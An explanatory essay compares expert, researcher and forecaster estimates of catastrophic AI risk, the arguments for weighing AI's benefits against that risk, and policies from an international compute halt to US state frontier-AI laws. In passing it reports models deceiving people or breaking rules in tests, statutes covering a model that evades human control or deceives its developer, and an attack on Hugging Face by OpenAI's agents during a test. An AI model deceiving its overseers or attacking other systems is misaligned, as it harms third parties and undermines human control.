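Both surveys may have drawn unrepresentative respondents. The London team emailed 99,516 authors and reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the number who started the survey. The final analysis uses 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of those emailed, and AI Impacts uses this lower rate when it compares the survey unfavourably with its own. Grace's sample is smaller but probably less distorted by who chose to answer.

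### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that has made predictions about AI since June 2025. Its experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who earned that title by making unusually accurate predictions, mostly in tournaments about world politics.

The panel partly addresses Dietterich's complaint about careless guesses. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. But good judgement about elections and wars over the next year or so may not help much in predicting what AI will do by 2100.

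*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, in April and May 2026, 57.5 percent of the experts and 69.8 percent of the superforecasters expected AI to have a "somewhat" or "very" positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Among the experts, 72.7 percent thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4 percent thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

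In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause a major harm event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to involve a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

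The 62 percent figure refers to major events, meaning those that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, so it is not a p(doom). One plane crash could meet that threshold. An expert can expect a major AI accident and still expect AI to have a positive effect overall, just as most people think the world is better for having cars, which kill far more than 50 people every year.

The institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive, over 800 million today, die within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI was assumed to improve. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. A later round, in June and July 2026, covered AI's possible benefits and included the same two scenarios.

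| Median expert's forecast | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The forecasts of benefits come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected rapid AI progress to raise annual economic growth in rich countries to 5 percent in 2050, more than double the recent rate. Many forecasters doubted that the gains would reach everyone, and they expected life satisfaction to stay nearly flat whatever happened.

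The same fast progress could therefore bring ten extra years of life and five times the risk of a global catastrophe. Experts can consistently forecast both, because they expect the benefits in a typical future and the catastrophe in only a small share of possible futures. People who hear only half of the forecast would misunderstand what these experts believe.

The 10 percent applies only if progress is rapid. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for AI in 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. A note on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains that it first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected.

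The difference matters because an expert might be sure that AI in 2030 will fall short of the rapid scenario and still expect 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid. Multiplying 10 percent by 23 percent would therefore not give a sound estimate. The figures allow only a rough range. If the risk under middling progress lies between the risks under the other two scenarios, an expert who gave the median answers would put the overall chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 between 2 and 10 percent.

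These forecasts also assume whatever precautions the experts expect, so they don't estimate the chance of catastrophe by default, meaning if present practice continues. The median expert gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

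### How far the estimates can be compared

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Assumption | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | None | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI | No limit | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | The long run | AI comes to outdo people at every task | 5% |
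| Panel experts, 2026 | AI-related death of over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | 10% |

The medians alone are a poor basis for ranking these groups because the groups were asked different questions. The panel's outcome includes disasters from which humanity could recover, such as a terrible pandemic designed with AI. It leaves out a takeover that kills a tenth of humanity or less, which many advocates would still consider an existential catastrophe. The summit's question covers every cause, while the others cover only AI.

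The gap between advocates and other AI researchers is probably still real. Counting nuclear war and pandemics would raise the summit's figure, but its 2100 deadline should lower it compared with a question that has no time limit. The two surveys are also more than two years apart. Some researchers may have become more worried since 2023, but a rise from 5 percent to 25 in the typical researcher's estimate would be a large change.

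This gap doesn't show which group is right. Advocates have usually spent longer on the arguments, but they chose their work because they found those arguments convincing. Most AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, and many have given the question little thought.

The two groups' estimates overlap. About one researcher in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25 percent chance, which was the median estimate at the summit. The lowest estimate at the summit was 5 percent, which was the median among researchers.

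## How advocates weigh AI's benefits against the risk

Many advocates expect AI to do enormous good, like the researchers and forecasters whose survey answers expressed both hope and fear. These advocates disagree with AI enthusiasts about how much risk people should accept to get the benefits, and how quickly to pursue them.

Dario Amodei has written long essays on both the benefits and the risks of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. It might cure most diseases, lengthen lives and speed up growth in poor countries. In the same essay, he denied being a "doomer" and said he focuses on the risks because they are all that stands between humanity and "a fundamentally positive future".

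*The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, is about AI's dangers, but Amodei calls humanity's odds "good" if people act decisively and carefully. He rejects the idea that something will go wrong by default. He worries instead that training produces many strange behaviours, a few of which might be both persistent and destructive. He compares this to raising children. Most people grow up with decent values, but a small fraction do severe harm, and an AI could become a much more powerful version of such a person.

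Amodei also runs a company that sells AI. By his account, Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in about a year, and the technology could earn trillions of dollars annually. Quartz said his warning came from "a podium built out of venture capital". He has a financial reason to believe that the benefits are huge and that stopping AI is, in his words, "fundamentally untenable". He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which weakens that motive but doesn't remove the pressure to keep up with rivals.

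Advocates who don't run AI companies, even Soares and Yudkowsky, have similar hopes. Scott Alexander also wants faster progress in most other fields. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), he argues that the fear of a few deaths from unethical research has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by delaying medical progress. He thinks expanding nuclear power at full speed might have led to one or two more Chernobyls, but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution.

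Alexander was responding to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared hostility to AI with the campaign against nuclear power. Aaronson wrote that the anti-nuclear campaigners were sure they were saving the world but left it dependent on fossil fuels. Alexander agreed about nuclear power, so he had to explain why AI was different. Aaronson has since changed his view, and now writes on his blog that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge civilisation would face in our lifetimes.

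### Why a small chance can decide the matter

The usual way to compare a likely benefit with an unlikely disaster is to calculate expected value. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results.

Suppose losing the whole world has a value of −1,000. Racing to build superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10. A slower approach cuts the risk to 2 percent, but its benefits are worth only half as much because they arrive later. Its expected value is 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 1,000, or +29, which makes it the better choice even though the race would probably go well.

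The answer changes if the benefits are larger. If success were worth 500 instead of 100, the race would score 350 and the slower approach 225. An advocate and an enthusiast can therefore agree that the risk is 10 percent but still disagree about what to do, because they value success differently.

### Never betting everything

Alexander uses a gambling analogy to explain why he treats AI differently. Imagine a casino where you start with $1,000 and can bet as much as you like, once a day, on a coin flip that either doubles your stake or loses it. You are slightly psychic and guess right 75 percent of the time. Each dollar you bet becomes $1.50 on average, so betting everything every day gives the highest average return. But if you do that for five flips, you have about a 24 percent chance of ending with $32,000 and a 76 percent chance of losing everything.

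| Bet on each flip | Average result | Median result | Chance of ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $7,594 | $0 | 76% |
| Half of what you have | $3,052 | $2,531 | 0% |
| $1 | $1,002.50 | $1,003 | 0% |

Betting everything gives the highest average only because about a quarter of gamblers win all five flips and leave with $32,000. After 50 flips, the chance of having any money left is about 1 in 1.8 million.

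The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet that you win with probability p, the stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of your money, so if p is 75 percent, you bet half. Under this rule, you bet everything only if you are certain to win.

Alexander considers science and technology "a great bet", and says most inventions risk only a small part of what humanity has. Society mostly recovered from leaded petrol and thalidomide, for example. But a technology that could destroy the world puts everything at risk. He imagines ten inventions like nuclear power, each equally likely to go well or badly. Some people would die in accidents, and everyone else would live in safety and abundance. With ten inventions like AI at the same odds, humanity would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of unimaginable abundance, and otherwise everyone would be dead.

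The even odds make this example more frightening than most advocates' estimates would. If each invention had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten. People may also face the gamble on superintelligence only once, whereas the Kelly rule is for repeated bets. Someone who valued every dollar equally and could play only once should bet the full $1,000.

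Taken literally, the rule would also forbid taking any chance of total ruin, however small. Alexander gives the first vaccination a 1 in 100 billion chance of having created a germ that killed everyone, and he doesn't think people should have refused it. He says that such gambles are sometimes acceptable and that a world which never tried to build AI would be "pretty depressing". His argument is a good reason to treat irrecoverable losses as a special case, but it doesn't establish how much risk is too much.

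A gambler can also walk out of the casino with $1,000. Humanity may not have an equally safe alternative.

### What delay costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that doing without superintelligence is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive today will be dead within decades unless medicine changes radically. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, also continue. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

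The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, has not withdrawn his warning. In his new paper, he addresses the narrower question of what would be best for people who are already alive.

His simplest model has only two options, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

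(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold falls to 33 percent if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, which is still above most advocates' p(doom). The 97 percent figure also assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. If each year counts 3 percent less than the one before, the threshold falls to about 44 percent.

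In reality people can also wait while researchers make AI safer, so Bostrom calculates how long they should. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. A year's wait lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But in his model 1 person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies during that year. Those deaths cost people a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has an 80 percent chance, so the loss is also about 2 points. The two nearly cancel, and the best wait is short. The general formula is

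best wait in years = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) / (m − n)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, m is the yearly death rate before superintelligence and n is the rate afterwards. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
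| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends long pauses in several cases. For example, someone who puts the risk at 50 percent and expects it to fall by a tenth a year should wait more than nine years, even if she cares only about people alive today.

The model probably overstates the harm of a short wait. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5 percent because that rate gives an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. Most people die when they are old, while the model spreads their deaths evenly over time. With a rate of 0.8 percent, the wait of 8.1 months becomes about eleven years, or somewhat less allowing for the aging of today's population.

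Bostrom sums up the results of his more detailed models as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before full use. Old, ill or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. If other research were about to cut deaths from ageing by 90 percent, a 50-year delay might make sense.

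He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Whose interests count

Bostrom's critics mainly object that he leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and Amodei, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

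One reader of the paper's forum version argued that the moral assumption practically decides the answer. If only living people matter and only AI can save them from death, they should obviously gamble. By the same reasoning, earlier generations should have bet everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He also defended working out what follows from a moral view without claiming the view is the whole truth.

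Counting future people can change when it is best to launch AI. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, and all other dangers together have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year. Under Bostrom's formula for living people, the best choice is to launch at once. But if the aim is for humanity to survive as long as possible, and a successful launch would remove the other dangers, the best wait is about 22 years. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers AI risk each year by more than the yearly risk from everything else.

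Even by this calculation, the risk doesn't have to reach zero. In an earlier paper of the same kind, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more risk than that. If so, a company's leaders could rationally go ahead when it would be better for humanity to wait.

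### When the stakes are vast and the chance is tiny

Multiplying probabilities by enormous stakes can also lead to absurd conclusions. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an immense reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying. But however small a probability you assign to his keeping the promise, he can name a reward so large that the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Critics suspect that arguments about human extinction work the same way.

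In 2013 Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This follows if the future could contain 10^16 people, since the reduction would then save 10^16 × 10^−8, or 100 million, lives on average. Haggstrom, who fears AI catastrophe himself, wrote in a 2016 book that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took this claim literally as a guide to policy.

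A risk of 5 or 10 percent is substantial. Even 5 percent is nearly twice the chance of rolling a double six. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so the argument doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people. At Carlsmith's low-end figure of 0.1 percent, the expected toll would still be 8 million.

The objection is stronger when applied to one person's efforts. A campaigner might change the probability of catastrophe by only one part in a hundred million, and nobody could measure that effect. But people accept similar reasoning about voting, where one ballot almost never decides an election. A government or a leading AI company can affect the risk far more than one campaigner can.

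Critics can also say that the 5 percent figure is poorly supported. The stranger in the thought experiment gets his way partly because his victim has no good evidence for any particular probability. Estimates of AI risk draw on some evidence, including tests in which models deceived people or broke rules, but turning those results into a probability is still largely guesswork.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks common calculations greatly exaggerate the value of preventing extinction. He says they contain three mistakes: treating a change in the risk over humanity's whole future as if it were a change in this century's risk, ignoring the other dangers that would remain, and assuming too readily that the future population will be huge.

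The first mistake makes Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point sound easier to achieve than it is. Humanity has at least a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting another billion years only if the average risk of extinction per century is below about 1 in 540,000. If the true risk is far above that, no single safety project this century can achieve even this tiny improvement.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century, but none from later ones, would raise the average to five. If the risk were 1 percent per century, removing this century's risk would raise the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century either way, so believing that the world is more dangerous doesn't make it more valuable to get through this century safely.

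Advocates can answer that AI risk may be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence. If people survive that period and an aligned superintelligence then protects them from other dangers, the future could be very long. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such a lasting fall in risk. His criticism weakens arguments that depend on astronomical numbers of future people much more than it weakens the argument from the 400 million, which counts only people alive now.

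### Whether uncertainty is a reason to go ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that anyone can estimate these probabilities. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody at the start of the printing or fossil fuel eras foresaw their effects. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also thinks people talk themselves into pessimism because it's much easier to describe how the world might end than how everything might hold together.

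Cowen has helped fund some AI safety work. But according to *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks the people who worry most are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023); "MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to say that a situation is completely uncertain and conclude that it will be fine. Alexander argues that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what would happen, and that would be a reason to worry.

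Alexander considered three ways to make Cowen's argument work. The first is that inventions hardly ever kill everyone, so AI probably won't. He replied that another comparison gives the opposite answer, because more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. The second is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. But dividing the harmless outcomes more finely makes the list longer without making extinction less likely. The third is that people should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compared this to doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, before anyone had studied the question.

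These replies show that uncertainty is no reason to think the risk is small, but they don't show that the risk is large. Alexander adds that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance, but this has the same weakness as Cowen's list of scenarios. "AI kills everyone" and "AI makes people immortal" can't both get 50 percent if AI might also do neither. Alexander needed specific arguments about AI to reach his own estimate of 33 percent.

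*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* offers a more charitable reading of Cowen. "Knightian" uncertainty is the kind that people can't reduce to probabilities. On this reading, Cowen is defending a rule that has served civilisation well, which is to be optimistic under such uncertainty and let people try things. The rule has an impressive record, but that record necessarily comes from inventions whose failures left people alive to recover. According to the Kelly argument, AI may be different in this respect.

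Cowen has another argument that Alexander's three replies don't address. He thinks the long stability most Americans have known is ending and people will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, so "ongoing stasis" isn't an option. AI could at least help with other existential dangers and keep the United States ahead of China. Like Bostrom, he compares AI with an alternative that is also dangerous. This is a serious objection to the view that stopping AI would make the world safe, but a weaker objection to going more slowly, because a dangerous world can still become more dangerous, and Cowen doesn't estimate how much harm a delay would do or how much risk it might remove.

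## Which policies follow from which view

People who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone tend to want an international halt. Those who see a smaller chance of catastrophe usually favour many partial measures at once, and those who worry about rare failures mostly favour testing, incident reports and audits. These links are loose, because a person's choice of policy also depends on how much risk they would accept, how well they think each measure would work, and whether they expect governments to adopt it.

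### An international halt

Colleagues of Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI turned the book's call for a halt into a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The rules for training a new model would depend on how many arithmetic operations the training used.

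| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |

The ban's limit would be low enough that nobody could legally train another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model.

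To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would search for hidden chips using supply records, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would have physical access to known chips, at least until someone invented tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

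The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, which is below the ban's threshold. Checking on researchers would involve interviews and whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so this may be feasible.

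Much of today's AI would stay legal. People could keep using existing models, and developers could build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The halt might end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose some of AI's benefits, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. If sanctions failed to stop a country from building superintelligence, coalition members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which could include sabotage or military force. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, and therefore suggest starting with transparency measures and building up in stages.

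The draft may already need revision. It presents its terms as sufficient if governments adopted them in 2025, but warns that limits on training would not be enough once an AI exists that can do much of the work of AI research. Governments would then also have to control how people use that AI. Christiano began his September 2026 statement with the possibility of AI taking over AI research, so any government interested in the draft would first need to find out how much of that research AI already does.

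People can support such an agreement without being nearly certain of doom. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify it, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. They add that a halt might also appeal to people who mainly fear mass unemployment or the misuse of AI. But someone could accept Soares and Yudkowsky's thesis and still oppose this treaty, for instance because they expect a secret project to evade it.

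### Many partial measures

MacAskill, who puts the risk of AI takeover at between 1 and 10 percent, wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. It includes alignment research, regulation and ways to slow the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems might improve very quickly by doing AI research themselves. He thinks a global halt is extremely unlikely, and that a badly designed one could let lagging developers catch up, so more developers would be competing if work resumed too early.

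He doesn't necessarily want to slow AI down before that period. In 2025 he was unsure whether faster progress at that point was good or bad, but leaned slightly towards good, because society would recognize the danger earlier and an intelligence explosion that started sooner would have fewer chips to run on. His position is unusual, but it shows that someone can take the risk of AI takeover seriously without wanting development to slow down immediately.

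One critic asked how such small measures could add up to delaying AGI by decades or making it safe. MacAskill's reply to Bensinger partly answers this. He asked how anyone could be so confident that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference.

MacAskill also said that a person could logically put the chance of ruin at 10 percent and believe that only a global moratorium could lower it, but that he knew nobody who did. In September 2026 Hubinger gave a figure above 10 percent while backing Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. But Hubinger leads a team that works on alignment, so he probably doesn't believe that only a moratorium could help. Christiano put the risk for the coming year at about 10 percent and expects it to depend on what precautions developers take. Someone with a similar estimate who called for a pause would be a counterexample only if they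 also thought nothing else would work.

Scher and colleagues call preventing superintelligence until the risks are under control "the only acceptable solution" and say that a 10 percent risk is reason enough. But they present this as a figure many experts would accept, not as their own estimate, and they concede that a pause of only five years might reduce the risk substantially.

"Acceptable" is also a different test from MacAskill's. Suppose partial measures would cut the risk from 10 percent to 5, and a halt would cut it to 1. Someone who won't accept a risk above 1 percent will want the halt, even if they agree that partial measures would help a lot. MacAskill's remark is probably right about the people he knows, but it leaves out a more common reason for supporting a pause.

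A higher estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily make a halt the better cause. For example, if a campaign for a halt has a 5 percent chance of success and a halt would remove 90 percent of the risk, the campaign removes 4.5 percent of the risk on average. If a package of smaller measures has a 50 percent chance of adoption and would remove 10 percent of the risk, it removes 5 percent on average. With these numbers, the package is slightly better whether the total risk is 10 percent or 95 percent.

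The result changes if the smaller measures hardly work. If they would remove only 1 percent of the risk, the campaign for a halt is worth nine times as much. People who think ordinary safety work will fail also tend to have a high p(doom), but their belief about safety work, more than their p(doom), makes a halt look like the only sensible policy.

The two camps support some of the same policies. MacAskill thinks it would be good for governments to be able to monitor computing power, which MIRI's plan also requires. Bensinger told Shlegeris that agreement on such measures mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or much higher.

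### Rules for a few large developers

Three American states have passed laws that fit the rare-failure view. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

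All three state laws apply to "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The training threshold is a hundred times higher than the one in MIRI's draft agreement, so a model that took 10^25 operations would be illegal under that agreement but not covered by any of the state laws.

The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision.

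A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces such risks, and then follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The table compares other provisions, using the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

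| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

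None of these laws presumes that a frontier model is dangerous. A developer can conclude that its model poses little risk, publish that conclusion and release the model the same day. To register in New York or Illinois, a developer must give details such as its owners and contacts, but need not prove that its model is safe. California's law opens by listing AI's possible benefits in medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science. It describes catastrophic risk as a concern about systems that companies develop without enough care.

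Daniel Didech, a state representative who spoke at the signing of the Illinois law, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel. He said that each had brought "enormous benefits while carrying real risks", and that governments had responded with safeguards instead of bans, the Daily Herald reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, perhaps partly because it changes little for them, since the leading developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

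The audits in Illinois are a real addition, but they check whether a company has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its fee can't depend on the result. Even so, a company could pass by perfectly following a weak framework.

The incident rules may also exclude useful warnings. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model can count without causing injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might not count. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was that kind of near miss, and engineers in other industries learn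 a great deal from near misses.

Congress could replace these laws before they have much effect. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would override them too. But the Senate draft would also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block models it considered unsafe.

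### Who has to prove what

A law about dangerous products must specify what happens when nobody knows whether a product is safe. Drug approval and ordinary product liability handle this uncertainty in opposite ways. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration, usually through clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective, so a drug stays off the market if the evidence is unclear.

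A ladder maker doesn't need such permission. If a ladder breaks, the injured person generally has to show that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and the ladder stays on sale if the evidence is unclear.

Drug approval delays some treatments that would have saved lives, and product liability lets some people get hurt before anything changes. Liability works reasonably well when the victims can sue and the company can afford to pay. It works badly for a disaster that bankrupts the company, and not at all for one that kills everyone. This weakness is the best argument for requiring approval before anyone builds superintelligence. Tegmark's complaint that nothing like the FDA stands in the way of such systems reflects a similar idea.

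An approval system needs a test that a safe product can pass. If a law required a developer to prove by testing alone that a model would almost never cause an irreversible disaster, the developer could need hundreds of millions of tests without a failure, so the law would amount to a ban. A regulator could accept other evidence instead, such as several independent safeguards, but someone would have to decide how much evidence was enough.

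The three state laws fall between the two systems. Developers have to investigate the risks and publish what they find, but they don't have to convince anyone that a model is safe before releasing it. For most violations, a state's attorney general has to prove the violation in court before the company can be fined. Agencies in New York and Illinois can impose penalties themselves for missing or false registrations, after a hearing. California shifts the burden of proof to the company in one situation. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their punishment, the company must prove that it would have punished them anyway.

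Other proposals would move the burden further in either direction. The Senate draft would let the government block a model, which is weaker than requiring permission for every model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill from February 2026, would have reduced liability for developers that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. They would have been liable for critical harms only if they had caused them intentionally or recklessly. MIRI's agreement goes furthest the other way, since nobody could build a superintelligence until the whole field had shown that it knew how to do so safely.

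People who hold the rare-failure view can support different rules for different uses of AI. They might favor ordinary liability for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but mandatory approval before an AI agent can control a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose building policy around superintelligence, and they find the usual idea of it incoherent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic new laws or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

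They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because after a method is invented, companies have to build useful products with it and people have to change how they work. Electric power brought factories few gains in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety failures, together with regulation, already limit how quickly AI spreads into high-stakes work. For example, the medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help in predicting an illness before a doctor has noticed it.

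They would rather make society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, whatever its cause, than restrict AI. They also want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty about AI, which the disclosure rules in the state laws would help do. They accept regulation of particular uses. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, for example, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading.

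Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Their warning is a serious objection to a halt. If they're right, MIRI's agreement could give governments decades of control over chips and researchers to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway.

But Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the median outcome and give no probability that it is wrong. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent can agree that AI will most likely turn out to be a normal technology and still want protection in case it doesn't. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories also does little to slow an AI company that uses its own models for research. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks come mainly from the use of AI after release, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of OpenAI's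 agents.

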